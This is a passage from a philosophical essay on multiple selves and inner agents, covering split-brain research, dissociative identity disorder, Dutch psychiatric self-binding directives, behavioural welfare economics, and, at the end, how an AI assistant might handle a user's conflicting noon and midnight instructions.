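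Performance did depend on where the item appeared. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures to each other on the left and pictures to words on the right, whichever way the patient answered. This counts against the idea that each hemisphere is an agent controlling its own hand, because information in the right hemisphere seems to guide the right hand and the voice as well.

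De Haan and colleagues consider three explanations for this unity, which may all be partly correct. Deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact may carry information between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or the patient may have learned "cross-cueing", in which one hemisphere slightly moves the eyes or face and the other detects the movement. If cross-cueing explains the unity, the patient could still contain two agents who have become good at signalling to each other. The deeper connections fit better with a single agent, though they can also join two agents.

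A later study of one patient, DDC, leaves both possibilities open. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that he was very poor at matching two items across the midline but felt very confident about his answers. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time. Either a slow route between the hemispheres or a habit of giving himself cues would produce this result.

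### New patients, and a centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested four more recent patients in Germany. Three had complete cuts. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon stopped about a centimetre short because an artery was becoming congested. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. In another, the patient named objects by touch. The table gives the number of correct answers.

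| Patient | Callosum | Touch located on the same hand | Touch located on the other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Cut completely | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Cut completely | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Cut completely | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

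TJ had only one attempt at naming an object in her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing there, although she could locate touches on that hand accurately. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks using her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She quickly completed most of the patterns with her left hand.

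These results support the classic picture, but the experimenters ran few trials and often stopped early when a patient struggled. NR was also less divided than the others. He copied the block patterns equally well with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

The German patients with complete cuts had their operations between six months and three years before the tests, whereas Pinto's patients had theirs decades before, as Discover notes. Pinto's patients may have had time to learn cues or strengthen other connections. Bekir and colleagues think cross-cueing may explain their apparent unity. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 symposium on split brains, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, the psychologist Michael Miller reported that some of the German patients showed no sign of unified control when they tried a version of Pinto's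 task while a device tracked their eyes. Edward de Haan, a co-author of Pinto's study, argued at the same symposium that the operation doesn't necessarily create two conscious agents.

BT's remaining fibres lie at the back of the corpus callosum, in a part that researchers associate with vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected him to fail the tests of touch and language. He passed all of them six years after the operation. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres was still widely coordinated in patients with partial cuts, but not in those with complete ones.

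The neuroscientist Christof Koch takes this as support for integrated information theory, which holds that a conscious mind exists wherever the parts of a system affect one another most strongly as a whole. On this theory, one mind becomes two when surgery leaves the whole brain less integrated than a single hemisphere, and cutting a few more fibres could make the difference. BT's results are consistent with this, but they show only that information passes between the hemispheres. Two agents with a fast connection would also pass the tests. Because so few patients fall between a complete cut and a centimetre of intact fibres, nobody knows whether performance collapses at some point or declines gradually.

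### Two thinkers and one person

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers but is one person. Roelofs writes in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that, for Schechter, if there are two minds in the patient, both are clearly rational agents, but neither knows itself as a separate individual. Each mind's self-knowledge is knowledge of the whole patient. If TJ's right hemisphere can think "I am holding a comb", the thought is about TJ, not about half of her brain.

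Pettit's view that persons are agents who can make pledges suggests how two thinkers could make up one person. If TJ promises to come back for another test, she makes a single promise, which she can keep only if both hemispheres go to the clinic. Neither hemisphere can make a promise that the other is free to ignore.

It remains unsettled whether a split-brain patient has two thinkers. De Haan and colleagues, who include Schechter, Pinto and researchers on the other side of the dispute, conclude in their review that the evidence is insufficient. They propose asking each hemisphere to make a free choice. A patient might choose one of four options and indicate it by imagining something specific, while a scanner measures activity in each hemisphere separately. If two agents chose independently and at random, they would agree a quarter of the time, and the chance of agreeing ten times in a row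 would be about one in a million.

Frequent disagreement between the hemispheres would be good evidence for two agents, but constant agreement would be less informative, because two agents might share the same habits or influence each other through the remaining connections.

### A body with several characters

Psychiatrists used to call dissociative identity disorder "multiple personality disorder". Under the American diagnostic manual of 1980, a patient received this diagnosis only if she had at least two distinct personalities that took turns controlling what she did. These identities are therefore successive selves, unlike the two hemispheres, which exist at the same time.

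Humphrey and Dennett (1989), in *Speaking for our selves*, investigated multiple personality disorder by attending a conference of therapists and meeting patients. They heard that a patient usually has a "host", who is in charge most of the time, and several "alters", who take over when the host can't cope. The host often can't remember what happened while an alter was in charge. One young man spent months trying to grow a beard, but somebody kept shaving off the stubble, and he didn't know who. Another patient refused to accept her diagnosis until she and her therapist learned that one of her alters was seeing a different therapist.

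Dennett compares a self to a centre of gravity to explain how a body could have two selves without having two beings inside it. A chair's centre of gravity has no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always moved exactly as one of its iron atoms did, it would be a mistake to think the centre of gravity was that atom.

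In Dennett's view, a self is a centre of narrative gravity, the point around which the story of someone's life holds together. He imagines a computer that isn't conscious but writes novels, the latest of which begins "Call me Gilbert." Engineers then give the computer wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's adventures start to match the robot's. If somebody hits the robot with a bat, the story soon includes an attack on Gilbert. Readers can use what they learn about Gilbert to predict what the robot will do, although there is no Gilbert inside the computer.

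One character is usually enough to make sense of everything a body says and does. Dennett says that there are two selves if the story is much more coherent with two characters. This is the same standard he uses for real patterns, and it is close to Ross's idea that selves are stories other people help to write. It allows more selves than the literal reading does, because a character can be useful for prediction without doing any thinking of its own.

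### How one identity comes to speak for the rest

Humphrey and Dennett give the self a more active role by comparing it to a head of state. Nobody in Washington has all the memories and hopes that people attribute to the United States, but the president speaks for the country and influences what it does next. In a person, whichever system currently gives the brain's language system something to say has a similar role, and they call it the "Head of Mind".

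On their account, a child does not start out with a Head of Mind. She and the people around her try out several pictures of who she is, and one usually prevails. In some people, the pictures are so evenly matched that they keep replacing one another. Each draws attention to some memories and blocks access to others, much as a new government plays down its predecessor's history.

Humphrey and Dennett compare the competition to what happens when each eye sees a different picture. If the brain can't merge the pictures, one takes over and the other disappears from view. No inner arbiter has to choose the winner, so their account avoids the regress of arbiters.

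### How good the evidence was in 1989

Humphrey and Dennett set out conditions for multiple personality disorder to be "real". Each identity should have roughly as little access to the others' memories as one person has to another's. Each should claim the body's current actions as her own, believe in her own importance and convince other people. The identities should also differ noticeably in style. Humphrey and Dennett separately asked whether the splitting had begun before therapy. They knew of no case that met all of these conditions.

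Patients seemed sincere, and often puzzled by what had happened to them. The evidence from outsiders was much weaker. Many patients had jobs and families, but few investigators had asked their relatives or colleagues about them. Often nobody seemed to have noticed anything very strange before the diagnosis. This is a serious gap on Humphrey and Dennett's own theory, since they think selves exist mainly to deal with other people.

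They also found preliminary evidence that patients' voice, handedness and brain blood flow changed when they switched identity. One specialist told them about a man who was sedated by 5 milligrams of Valium in one identity but stayed lively after 50 milligrams in another. Such differences would support separate identities only if they were greater than an actor could produce by playing two parts. An actor who works himself into a rage on stage may also have a faster pulse and a different voice.

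In the memory tests they cite, one identity could not recall new information that another had learned, although new physical skills carried over. But a patient who fails to report a memory may still have it. One identity could learn a list of words, and another could then learn a similar list. If the first list interferes with learning the second, as it would in anyone else, the memory affects both identities, whatever the patient says about it. Such interference would be much stronger evidence that the identities share information than a sincere report of amnesia is that they don't.

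### Trauma or suggestion

According to the trauma-based explanation, the disorder begins when a child can't fit severe abuse into a single account of her life. Humphrey and Dennett heard that perhaps 95 per cent of patients had suffered sexual or physical abuse in childhood. They describe the partly reconstructed case of Mary, whose stepfather abused her from the age of four. Part of her kept the memories while the rest carried on as if nothing had happened. Other identities developed later, including an angry one who took over in quarrels and a flirtatious one who took over with boys. Having several identities made life easier for her at first, which would explain why they lasted.

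The sociocognitive explanation is that the identities come from suggestion and from what the patient and therapist expect. A therapist hypnotises a confused and suggestible patient and asks to speak to another part of her. Something answers and gets a name, and it soon develops a character. Humphrey and Dennett compare this to the nineteenth-century outbreak of hysterical paralysis, when enthusiastic doctors produced the symptoms they were looking for.

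The history of the diagnosis fits this explanation quite well. Doctors had reported only about 200 cases by 1980, but around 4,000 patients were known by 1989. Early patients typically had two or three identities, whereas one later survey found a median of eleven. Doctors outside North America seldom made the diagnosis. Therapists could answer that they had learned to recognise a condition others missed, but that wouldn't easily explain why the number of identities per patient went up.

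Some cases are harder to blame on therapists. Humphrey and Dennett saw a recording of a woman's first and only session of hypnosis, in which she turned into a character called "Death" who threatened both her and the hypnotist. Humphrey and Dennett think trauma makes a child liable to develop several selves, but that it usually takes outside influence to complete the process.

They also argue that how the selves originated doesn't determine whether they are real. One patient, Frances, got the names of her identities from her abusive father. They think she would have been just as multiple if a sympathetic therapist had suggested the identities to her at thirty. They have a point, since a habit that someone was taught is still a habit. But the origin does affect the test of persistence. An identity that appears only when a therapist asks for it is less independent than one that opens bank accounts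 and makes friends without encouragement.

### Could an ordinary person be a group?

Gazzaniga believes that everyone's mind is a bundle of partly independent systems, that its apparent unity is an illusion, and that split-brain surgery exposes this disunity. Roelofs asks whether such systems could be agents. If so, every person would be a group agent without knowing it.

The obvious objection is that people would notice. The members of a committee know that they are members, and the committee can act only because they do. A person, by contrast, just thinks "I". Roelofs answers that agents could manage without any thought of themselves as individuals if they were connected closely enough, and could think only of what "we" are doing. The example is an imaginary couple, Alfie and Bettie, who use brain implants to meet four conditions:

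- each can move the other's body as directly as their own;
- each automatically has the gist of the other's evidence;
- each can correct the other's beliefs without having to speak;
- the same reasons for action apply to both, so that neither has to know whose welfare is at stake.

Suppose Bettie concludes that they don't need bread. Alfie has noticed that they do, and her belief changes. She then decides that they should buy some, and because Alfie's body is nearer the shop, his legs start walking. We could also describe the couple as one agent that thought it had enough bread, changed its mind and went to buy some. Neither Alfie nor Bettie has to know which of the two they are, so our own lack of awareness of inner agents doesn't show that there are none.

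Carol Rovane would say that there is now only one agent, with two bodies. She distinguishes agents by their rational points of view. A rational point of view is a set of attitudes that comes with a commitment to making the whole set rationally unified, and Alfie and Bettie share one such set. Rovane's view is similar to Millgram's idea that a self marks which beliefs have to be consistent with one another.

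Roelofs replies that integration comes in degrees. If the implants are slower than the connections within a brain, Alfie's thoughts will be tied more closely to each other than to Bettie's. Alfie may jump to a conclusion while Bettie is still checking, and one of them may try to lift an arm that the other is holding still. Describing them as two agents would then help explain what the couple does. Roelofs regards the rule that an agent can't contain another agent as a convention about the word "agent", which we can drop when it is unhelpful.

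Rovane could reply that one important reason for identifying agents is to talk to them and try to persuade them. Nobody can reason with Alfie separately, because Bettie hears everything and helps to form every reply. Roelofs grants this but points out that we also identify agents to explain what happens. So Rovane and Roelofs are partly answering different questions. A psychologist may need to mention both Alfie and Bettie, while somebody who wants to make an agreement can deal only with the couple.

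Roelofs accepts that the argument establishes only a possibility. To show that an ordinary person is a group agent, a researcher would have to find clusters of thoughts that are closely connected internally and sometimes lead to conflicting conclusions. The two hemispheres are obvious candidates, but if a centimetre of fibres is enough to remove every sign of division that Bekir and colleagues tested for in BT, an intact callosum probably connects them too well to form two such clusters. However, simple bedside tasks could have missed subtler conflicts.

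### A hemisphere, an alter and a temptation

The tests of agency give different results for a hemisphere after a complete cut, an alter and a dieter's temptation to eat cake.

| Test | Hemisphere | Alter | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Little sign of separate ones | Yes, according to patients | Yes, the cake |
| Information | Yes, in experiments | Partly, if the amnesia is real | No |
| Control | Disputed | Yes, but only in turn | Only through the dieter |
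| Responsiveness | Apparently | Apparently | No, the dieter does the adjusting |
| Persistence | Yes, for life | Often, perhaps with a therapist's help | It returns when cake does |

A hemisphere does well on the information criterion, which most of the other candidates fail. It also seems to be responsive. When Joe guessed too low, his left hand pointed up, and some patients have got round an obstacle by pressing a pencil into their palm. The verdict on control depends on whether Pinto's results or the German ones prove more typical. The case is weakest on aims, because nothing in TJ's tests suggests that her hemispheres have different ones. There would be a strong case for two agents if her left hand regularly reached for cake while her right hand pushed it away.

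An alter has more distinctive aims, such as shaving off a beard that the host is trying to grow. Like the diner's night self, it controls the whole body while it is in charge, so the same question arises of whether it is just the person at a certain time. The answer may be different for an alter, since the diner looked like one agent partly because at nine she still remembered the plan she had made at noon. If an alter's amnesia is genuine, many such memories are missing, but otherwise the alter looks more like a person in an extreme mood that has been given a name.

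Split-brain patients and people with several identities give us a reason to take inner agents seriously because information in one part of them, or from one period of their lives, seems not to reach another. The dieter has no such barrier, since she remembers her plan while she eats the cake. Her temptation has little more than an aim, because it can't order cake without her or find out which restaurants serve it except through what she knows.

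## Patients who bind their later selves, and the true preferences of policy

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and mania, and many are well in between. During a manic episode, a person may feel elated, hardly sleep, spend their savings in a week and see no need for treatment. Some people, while well, therefore instruct their doctors to treat them during the next episode even if they refuse. This instruction is called a self-binding directive, or a Ulysses contract. Ulysses wanted to listen to the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

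King's College London's *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions* describes the directive as a way to control one's "future unwell self". The diner does something similar when she books a restaurant that serves no dessert, but nobody has to use force on her. A patient who writes a directive asks other people to use force on her later, when she is telling them to stop, so they need to know which of her instructions to follow.

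### How Dutch law handles a directive

The Netherlands has had legal rules for these directives since 2008. The current rules are in the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), an act on compulsory mental health care that took effect in 2020.

1. A patient aged 16 or over who can reasonably judge her own interests draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. An independent doctor or another approved expert certifies that she has this ability.
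2. The directive describes when she must receive compulsory care, what kinds she may receive, how long it may last and when it must stop. It also has an expiry date.
3. She signs it, and so do the clinician and the institution's medical director. The public prosecutor gets a copy.
4. When the circumstances arise, the prosecutor asks a judge to authorise treatment. As Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain, the judge considers whether a mental disorder is creating a risk of serious harm, and whether compulsory care is necessary, proportionate and likely to work.

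The patient can withdraw the directive, but only by the same procedure, including the certificate. If she tears up her copy during a manic episode, it remains in force. The act therefore gives the patient authority to make or cancel the directive only when she can judge her interests.

Patients want directives mainly so that treatment can start early. In a release from Ruhr University Bochum (2023), the ethicist Matthé Scholten explains that social and financial damage often occurs before a patient meets the usual conditions for compulsory admission. Van Melle and four colleagues (2023) interviewed seven Dutch patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient never became dangerous enough for doctors to step in without a directive. A psychologist described another whose hospital stay could double if medication started late.

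But few Dutch patients have a directive, and the courts can be too slow for one to help. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment was urgent, yet the authorisation did not arrive within the expected three days. The Dutch government has drafted a bill that would let clinicians begin treatment once the prosecutor had applied to the judge. The president of the Hoge Raad, the country's supreme court, received the bill for comment in May 2025.

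Acting sooner, however, makes doctors more likely to overrule a capable patient who has changed her mind. Under the present act, they must respect a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless she can't reasonably judge her interests, her life is in acute danger or she puts others at serious risk. A woman who is only slightly manic may still be able to judge her interests.

### What patients think of their decisions when ill

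*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for someone to state that her advance care plan should apply even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent said yes, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent said no. The team could analyse the reasons given by 565 of them, many of whom gave more than one.

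| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Neutral (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts a person's thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| A person's thinking can still be valid when she is ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Directives are hard to write or apply | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and most of those who gave reasons were white, well-educated women. The question was also slightly leading, since it began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea, and it didn't mention force. But many respondents knew what compulsory treatment was like. Doctors had detained 36 per cent of the supporters at least once, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents.

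Some supporters wrote as if they became somebody else. One said of her episodes, "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". Gergel and colleagues suggest that people may use deliberately exaggerated language to distance themselves from their illness. Her argument also makes a literal interpretation unlikely. She gave the change as a reason for doctors to follow her plan, but if she really became a different person, they would be treating one person according to another person's plan.

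Patients who opposed binding their later selves were more inclined to claim the decisions they made when ill as their own. One said they enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic and did the most damage when depressed, but they did not expect to convince a psychiatrist of this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human".

### If the well self and the ill self were two people

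If the selves are literally separate agents, a directive lets one agent arrange for doctors to coerce another. Nobody can commit her neighbour to hospital by signing a form, so the well self's signature could not count as the ill self's consent.

Doctors might still have a reason to intervene. The ill self is spending the well self's money and may injure the body they share, so stopping her would be like stopping a man from emptying his housemate's bank account. But this would justify only what was needed to prevent harm to the well self, even if her directive asked for more. Treating the two selves as separate agents would also make successful treatment look alarming, because medication that ends the episode would end the ill self, who may have done nothing worse than overspend. Even people who object to compulsory treatment don't object that it ends someone's existence.

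In *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, Posner (1997), an American judge who helped to found the economic analysis of law, examined what multiple selves imply for law and public policy. His earlier book *Aging and Old Age* had suggested treating a person's young and old selves as two people. The young self decides how much to save, and the old self has to live on the savings. On this view, compulsory pension contributions protect one person from another, rather than protecting someone from her own choices.

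That argument fits pensions better than directives, because a compulsory pension protects a later self from an earlier one, while a directive gives an earlier self power over a later one. If the two selves are different people, it is unclear why the earlier one should decide for the later one.

The ill self is a slightly stronger candidate for agency than the diner's night self. Her aims can be very different from those of the well self, and during an episode she controls the whole body. She can respond to consequences, for example by hiding her symptoms to avoid admission. She may also persist in a recognisable form, since one respondent described the same thoughts and plans returning with each illness. But she has little information of her own. She normally remembers signing the directive, and she knows the doctors because she chose them. By Pettit's criterion, most of the links that make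 an earlier and a later self the same agent are intact.

### If they are one person

The economist Thomas Schelling asked which self a helper should side with. In one of his examples, a pregnant woman tells her obstetrician to give her no anaesthetic during labour, even if she asks for it. Schelling did not think there was a general rule for such cases. The obstetrician can't settle how much her wishes during labour should count by asking what she will be grateful for afterwards, because she will be out of pain then, just as she was when she made the request.

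The same problem affects evidence about psychiatric patients. Gergel and colleagues mention earlier research in which a substantial proportion of patients thought, looking back, that their involuntary treatment had been justified. This is reassuring, but the patients gave this opinion after recovering.

Schelling also discussed why the law doesn't enforce promises people make to themselves. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who promises herself not to drink can let herself off an hour later. The Dutch act avoids this by requiring other people's signatures and making the directive difficult to withdraw.

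Ordinarily, a person's latest decision overrides earlier ones. A patient who agreed to an operation last week can refuse it this morning. A self-binding directive reverses this rule, so it needs a justification. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and found that one argument for directives is that they promote autonomy. Autonomy means governing oneself, so this argument works only if the patient being treated is the same person who signed the directive.

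Most respondents to the British survey seemed to rely on capacity, the ability to make a decision about treatment. If mania has removed this ability, the patient's refusal carries less weight for the same reason that a delirious patient's does. This justification involves one person and no contest between selves. It also fits the subpersonal reading, on which the illness may disrupt a real process, such as weighing consequences. A clinician could check for such a disruption by asking the patient to explain what might happen if she went home. The test should not depend on whether she agrees to treatment, or every refusal would count as proof that she lacked capacity.

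Some ethicists would go further and enforce a directive while the patient still has capacity. One proposal is to put her long-term values above those she has when ill. This would permit early treatment, but it is harder to defend because people's values can change for good reasons. Someone who has come to value her manic periods may look to others much like someone who values them only because she is ill.

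The as-if reading lets doctors describe the patient as two agents with different wishes, and perhaps predict when she will refuse, but it gives them no reason to prefer either agent's wishes.

### Four rules for choosing between selves

Behavioural welfare economists face the same problem when they advise governments on what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. They often give more weight to the planner than to the doer, for instance when they recommend enrolling workers in a pension automatically. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, examine what could justify this.

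They describe a person as a hundred successive selves. The first prefers A to B, and the hundredth prefers B to A. They then consider four rules for deciding which preference should count.

- **Present self.** The hundredth self decides, because she is the one choosing now. This matches the traditional view that consumers are the best judges of their own good.
- **First self.** The first self decides, provided that she makes a contract with her future selves and takes responsibility for the results. A self-binding directive has roughly this form.
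- **Majority.** If 51 selves prefer A and 49 prefer B, A wins.
- **Weighting.** Some selves count for more than others, perhaps because they are more rational or more mature.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo find the first two rules arbitrary, because being first or last does not give a self authority. They think behavioural welfare economists would accept the first-self rule only when the first self was the planner, and would then side with her because she plans well, not because she came first.

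The majority rule has a similar problem. If the 51 selves are short-sighted doers, few economists would follow them. The rule also weights all selves equally without justification, and its result depends on how we count selves. Suppose a woman is ill for the first four weeks of a year and the last three, and well for the 45 weeks in between. She wants treatment only when she is well. If each week counts as a self, treatment wins by 45 votes to 7. If each unbroken period of health or illness counts as a self, treatment loses by 2 votes to 1.

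A weighting rule needs a basis for setting the weights. Suppose the diner's noon self values salad over cake by 10 units, and her night self values cake over salad by 4. Salad wins if the noon self gets more than 2/7 of the total weight, and cake wins if it gets less. We can't infer from her choices what that share should be.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider giving authority to the selves between the ages of 30 and 40, as the mature and reasonable ones. But a person can change her mind during those ten years. Giving authority to the self at 35 would settle such conflicts, but it would ignore differences between people, since one person may understand her life best at 24 and another at 67.

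The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging people towards better choices, shares some of these doubts. Mitrouchev and Buonomo cite his point that giving in to the doer may lead to one of the high points of a person's life, even if she had planned otherwise and regrets it later. Sunstein concludes that we need an outside standard for what makes someone's life go better. Setting that standard requires a judgement about value, which no method of counting selves can replace.

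### The inner rational agent

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more basic objection. They argued that behavioural welfare economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell causes mistakes, so the economist tries to remove their effects and recover the agent's "true" preferences. Infante and colleagues argued that psychology gives us no reason to think this "inner rational agent" exists.

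Suppose the diner eats in a cafeteria, where she takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. She knows what both dishes are and has made no error in reasoning. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, she might still prefer whichever dish she sees first. If so, an economist who called this a bias and looked for her true preference would not find a stable one by correcting for mistakes.

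The inner rational agent is also a homunculus, and a weaker one than the planner in Thaler and Shefrin's model, which can act, for example by leaving the cashews in the pantry. The inner rational agent has an aim, but its only information is what the economist imagines the diner would know if she were better informed. It has no control over what she does, since economists infer its preferences from cases where she fails to act on them. Mitrouchev and Buonomo add that nobody has convincingly explained its psychology, or whether some mental process produces its preferences or economists just assume them.

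One defence, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that an economist can ask what someone would prefer if she were not making a mistake, and need not suppose that an agent inside her already has that preference. This seems right when there is independent evidence of a mistake. If the diner is allergic to nuts and doesn't know that the cake contains them, we can say that she would rather have the fruit without supposing that a second diner inside her knew about the nuts. The defence is less useful in the cafeteria, where we don't know what would count as correcting her.

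The economist Douglas Bernheim denies that his approach needs true preferences. In the method he developed with Antonio Rangel, an economist starts from a person's choices and sets aside those she made under a misunderstanding. One option counts as better than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her remaining choices conflict, the method leaves the two options unranked. This method is more modest than the weighting rule that Mitrouchev and Buonomo attribute to Bernheim and Rangel, in which only a fully rational self counts. Bernheim also objects to terms such as "present bias" and "self-control problems", because using them means assuming which choice is the mistake.

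This answers the criticism, but if the diner understands her options both at noon and at nine, Bernheim's method can't rank salad above cake. An economist who wants to recommend the salad has to find some defect in her evening choice.

Sunstein's defence relies on what people say they want. Many smokers and dieters ask for help with self-control, so helping them follows their own judgement. This defence doesn't need an inner agent either, but people usually ask for help when they aren't tempted, so it still faces Schelling's question of why what they want at that moment should count for more.

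Sugden would stop looking for true preferences. He thinks economists should help give people opportunities to get whatever they want at the time, even if their wants are inconsistent. He describes a responsible agent as someone who treats her past and future actions as her own, even those she doesn't now want. Mitrouchev and Buonomo object that some further self would have to gather these actions into one story, and they call this self "a soul or a ghost". But the diner can accept that she ordered the cake, and pay for it, without a further self to connect her actions. A better objection is that Sugden's view offers little guidance about a directive, which gives a patient an opportunity now by taking one away later.

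### Whether authority depends on what the selves are

Mitrouchev and Buonomo hold that economists should settle what makes someone the same individual over time before deciding which of her preferences has authority. If John at 10 and John at 40 are different individuals, they argue, it is unclear why either one's preferences should govern the other. They examine four answers, which base identity on psychology, the body, a person's story about herself, or her place in society. They find serious problems with the first three and regard the fourth as promising but unsettled.

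They also suggest that economists would have more reason to respect John's rational preferences if psychological links such as stable preferences make him one individual, and more reason to adopt an approach like Sugden's if his own story does.

This second step is doubtful. Suppose that in March John wants to stay in his university job, and in June he wants to leave it and travel. Whatever makes him the same man in both months, both wishes are his. Memory connects him to each of them, and he can fit either into his life story. Mitrouchev and Buonomo acknowledge that they haven't shown which choice is better for John. Similarly, even if we are certain that the same woman made two contradictory wills, we still need a rule that the later one counts.

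The first step is partly right. A directive expresses self-government only if the patient who signs it is the same person the doctors later treat, so anyone who accepts the literal reading has to justify enforcing directives in some other way. The majority and weighting rules depend even more on what selves are, because we can't count or weigh selves until we know where one ends and the next begins.

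But doctors and judges don't need a complete theory of identity. The Dutch act treats the patient as one person throughout, and a judge applying it considers her capacity, the risk of harm and what she wrote. The judge can do this without deciding whether memory, the body or a life story makes her the same woman, or choosing between the subpersonal and as-if readings. Evidence about a disrupted process could still help to show that she lacks capacity.

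The judge can even allow that identity may matter less than the strength of the connections between the patient at an earlier and a later time, a view associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit. A directive from last spring probably reflects the patient's values better than one from twenty years ago. The Dutch requirement of an expiry date makes sense for this reason, and it doesn't imply that the patient becomes a new person on that date.

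People who agree that the patient is one person can still disagree about the value of her manic episodes. The respondent who found mania enjoyable and productive could agree with a psychiatrist that the same person is present before, during and after an episode. They could also agree about how much money she was likely to spend. They might still disagree about whether those weeks were a part of her life worth protecting or a harm that her doctors should prevent.

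## An AI assistant asked to serve one self

A judge who applies a self-binding directive has a signed document, an expert's certificate and time to read them. An AI assistant can receive instructions that conflict just as much and have only a chat history to help it decide. Suppose a user tells her assistant at noon to block any food order after ten at night, then at midnight tells it to order a pizza. It can't follow both instructions, and someone who thinks in terms of planners and doers may say that it has two principals and must choose between them.

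### What a principal has to be able to do

In common-law countries, the law of agency covers people who act for others, such as lawyers and estate agents. Someone becomes a principal when she shows that she wants another party to act on her behalf and under her control, and that party agrees. The agent must follow her lawful instructions, tell her relevant facts and account for any money he handles. She can normally withdraw his authority at any time. A principal doesn't have to be a human being and can, for example, be a company.

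Whatever the legal status of an AI assistant, this relationship suggests five things that a principal must be able to do:

- give instructions;
- be identified, so that the assistant can tell her instructions from anyone else's;
- be consulted when something unexpected happens;
- change her mind;
- receive an account of what the assistant did for her.

The planner has trouble meeting the second condition. A password identifies the user but not which part of her is giving the instruction, and the time of day is a poor guide to that. If her flight was late and she has had no dinner, the midnight order may be sensible. If the assistant instead goes by content and attributes every far-sighted instruction to the planner, its own judgement of what is far-sighted determines which instructions it obeys.

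Consulting the planner is no easier. If the assistant asks at midnight whether the block should stand, the user will be hungry when she answers. It could wait until noon, but it would still be asking the same woman, just after lunch. The assistant also can't report to the planner in confidence, as a lawyer could to each of two clients in separate matters, because anything it tells one sub-agent it also tells the other.

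A principal must also be able to change her mind. The planner can revise its instructions when it learns new facts, but if it came to care only about tonight, it would no longer be the planner. An interest in Ainslie's sense is even more rigid, because it is named after its goal.

| Condition | Planner | Doer | Interest in late food | Whole person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | Through the user | Through the user | No | Yes |
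| Can be identified | Only by guesswork | Only by guesswork | By its object | Yes |
| Can be consulted | Not separately | Not separately | No | Yes |
| Can change its mind | About means | About means, for tonight | No | Yes |
| Can receive an account | Not separately | Not separately | No | Yes |

A successive self is a better candidate for principal than any of these parts. The noon self is the whole woman at noon, so at noon she can give instructions, answer questions and change her mind. But the assistant has to act at midnight, when she isn't there to consult. If she still exists then, she is the same woman who is asking for pizza. If she has literally ceased to exist, the comparison with the law weakens her claim, because an agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies.

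### Obeying the latest instruction or the standing one

The simplest design obeys the latest instruction, so the assistant orders the pizza. This is the ordinary rule for one person, but if the noon and midnight selves are separate agents, it lets whichever of them is using the phone decide. Either way, the user doesn't get the help she wanted, because she wanted her midnight request to fail and the assistant drops the block as soon as she complains.

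An assistant could obey the standing instruction instead and refuse the order. This assumes either that the noon self has authority over the midnight self or that a person's rules outrank her exceptions. Refusing fails when she didn't foresee the occasion in setting the rule, as with the late flight. She also needs some way to end the block, because an assistant that treats every request to lift it as a sign of temptation will never lift it.

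A notice period helps with the second problem. Suppose the pizza is worth 6 to the user when it arrives at midnight, and feeling well at eight the next morning is worth 10. She discounts both by Ainslie's hyperbola, dividing each value by 1 plus 0.2 for every hour of delay. At noon the pizza is worth 6 ÷ 3.4 = 1.8 and the good morning is worth 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so she asks for the block. At midnight the pizza is worth 6 and the good morning is worth 10 ÷ 2.6 = 3.8, so she wants the pizza.

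Her preference reverses at five in the afternoon, when the pizza and a good night are each worth 2.5 to her. If lifting the block takes eight hours' notice, she must give it by four o'clock, when she still prefers a good night. Asking her at midnight to wait two minutes and confirm would achieve very little, because the pizza would still be worth almost 6.

The notice period works without anyone deciding which self is in charge. But the user can't give eight hours' notice of a late flight, so the assistant still needs a way to handle exceptions.

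### Serving a weighted composite

A third design gives every self some weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed the idea for people making decisions about their own lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post about his book on the subject, he explains that he wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adoption. He proposes treating himself as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values.

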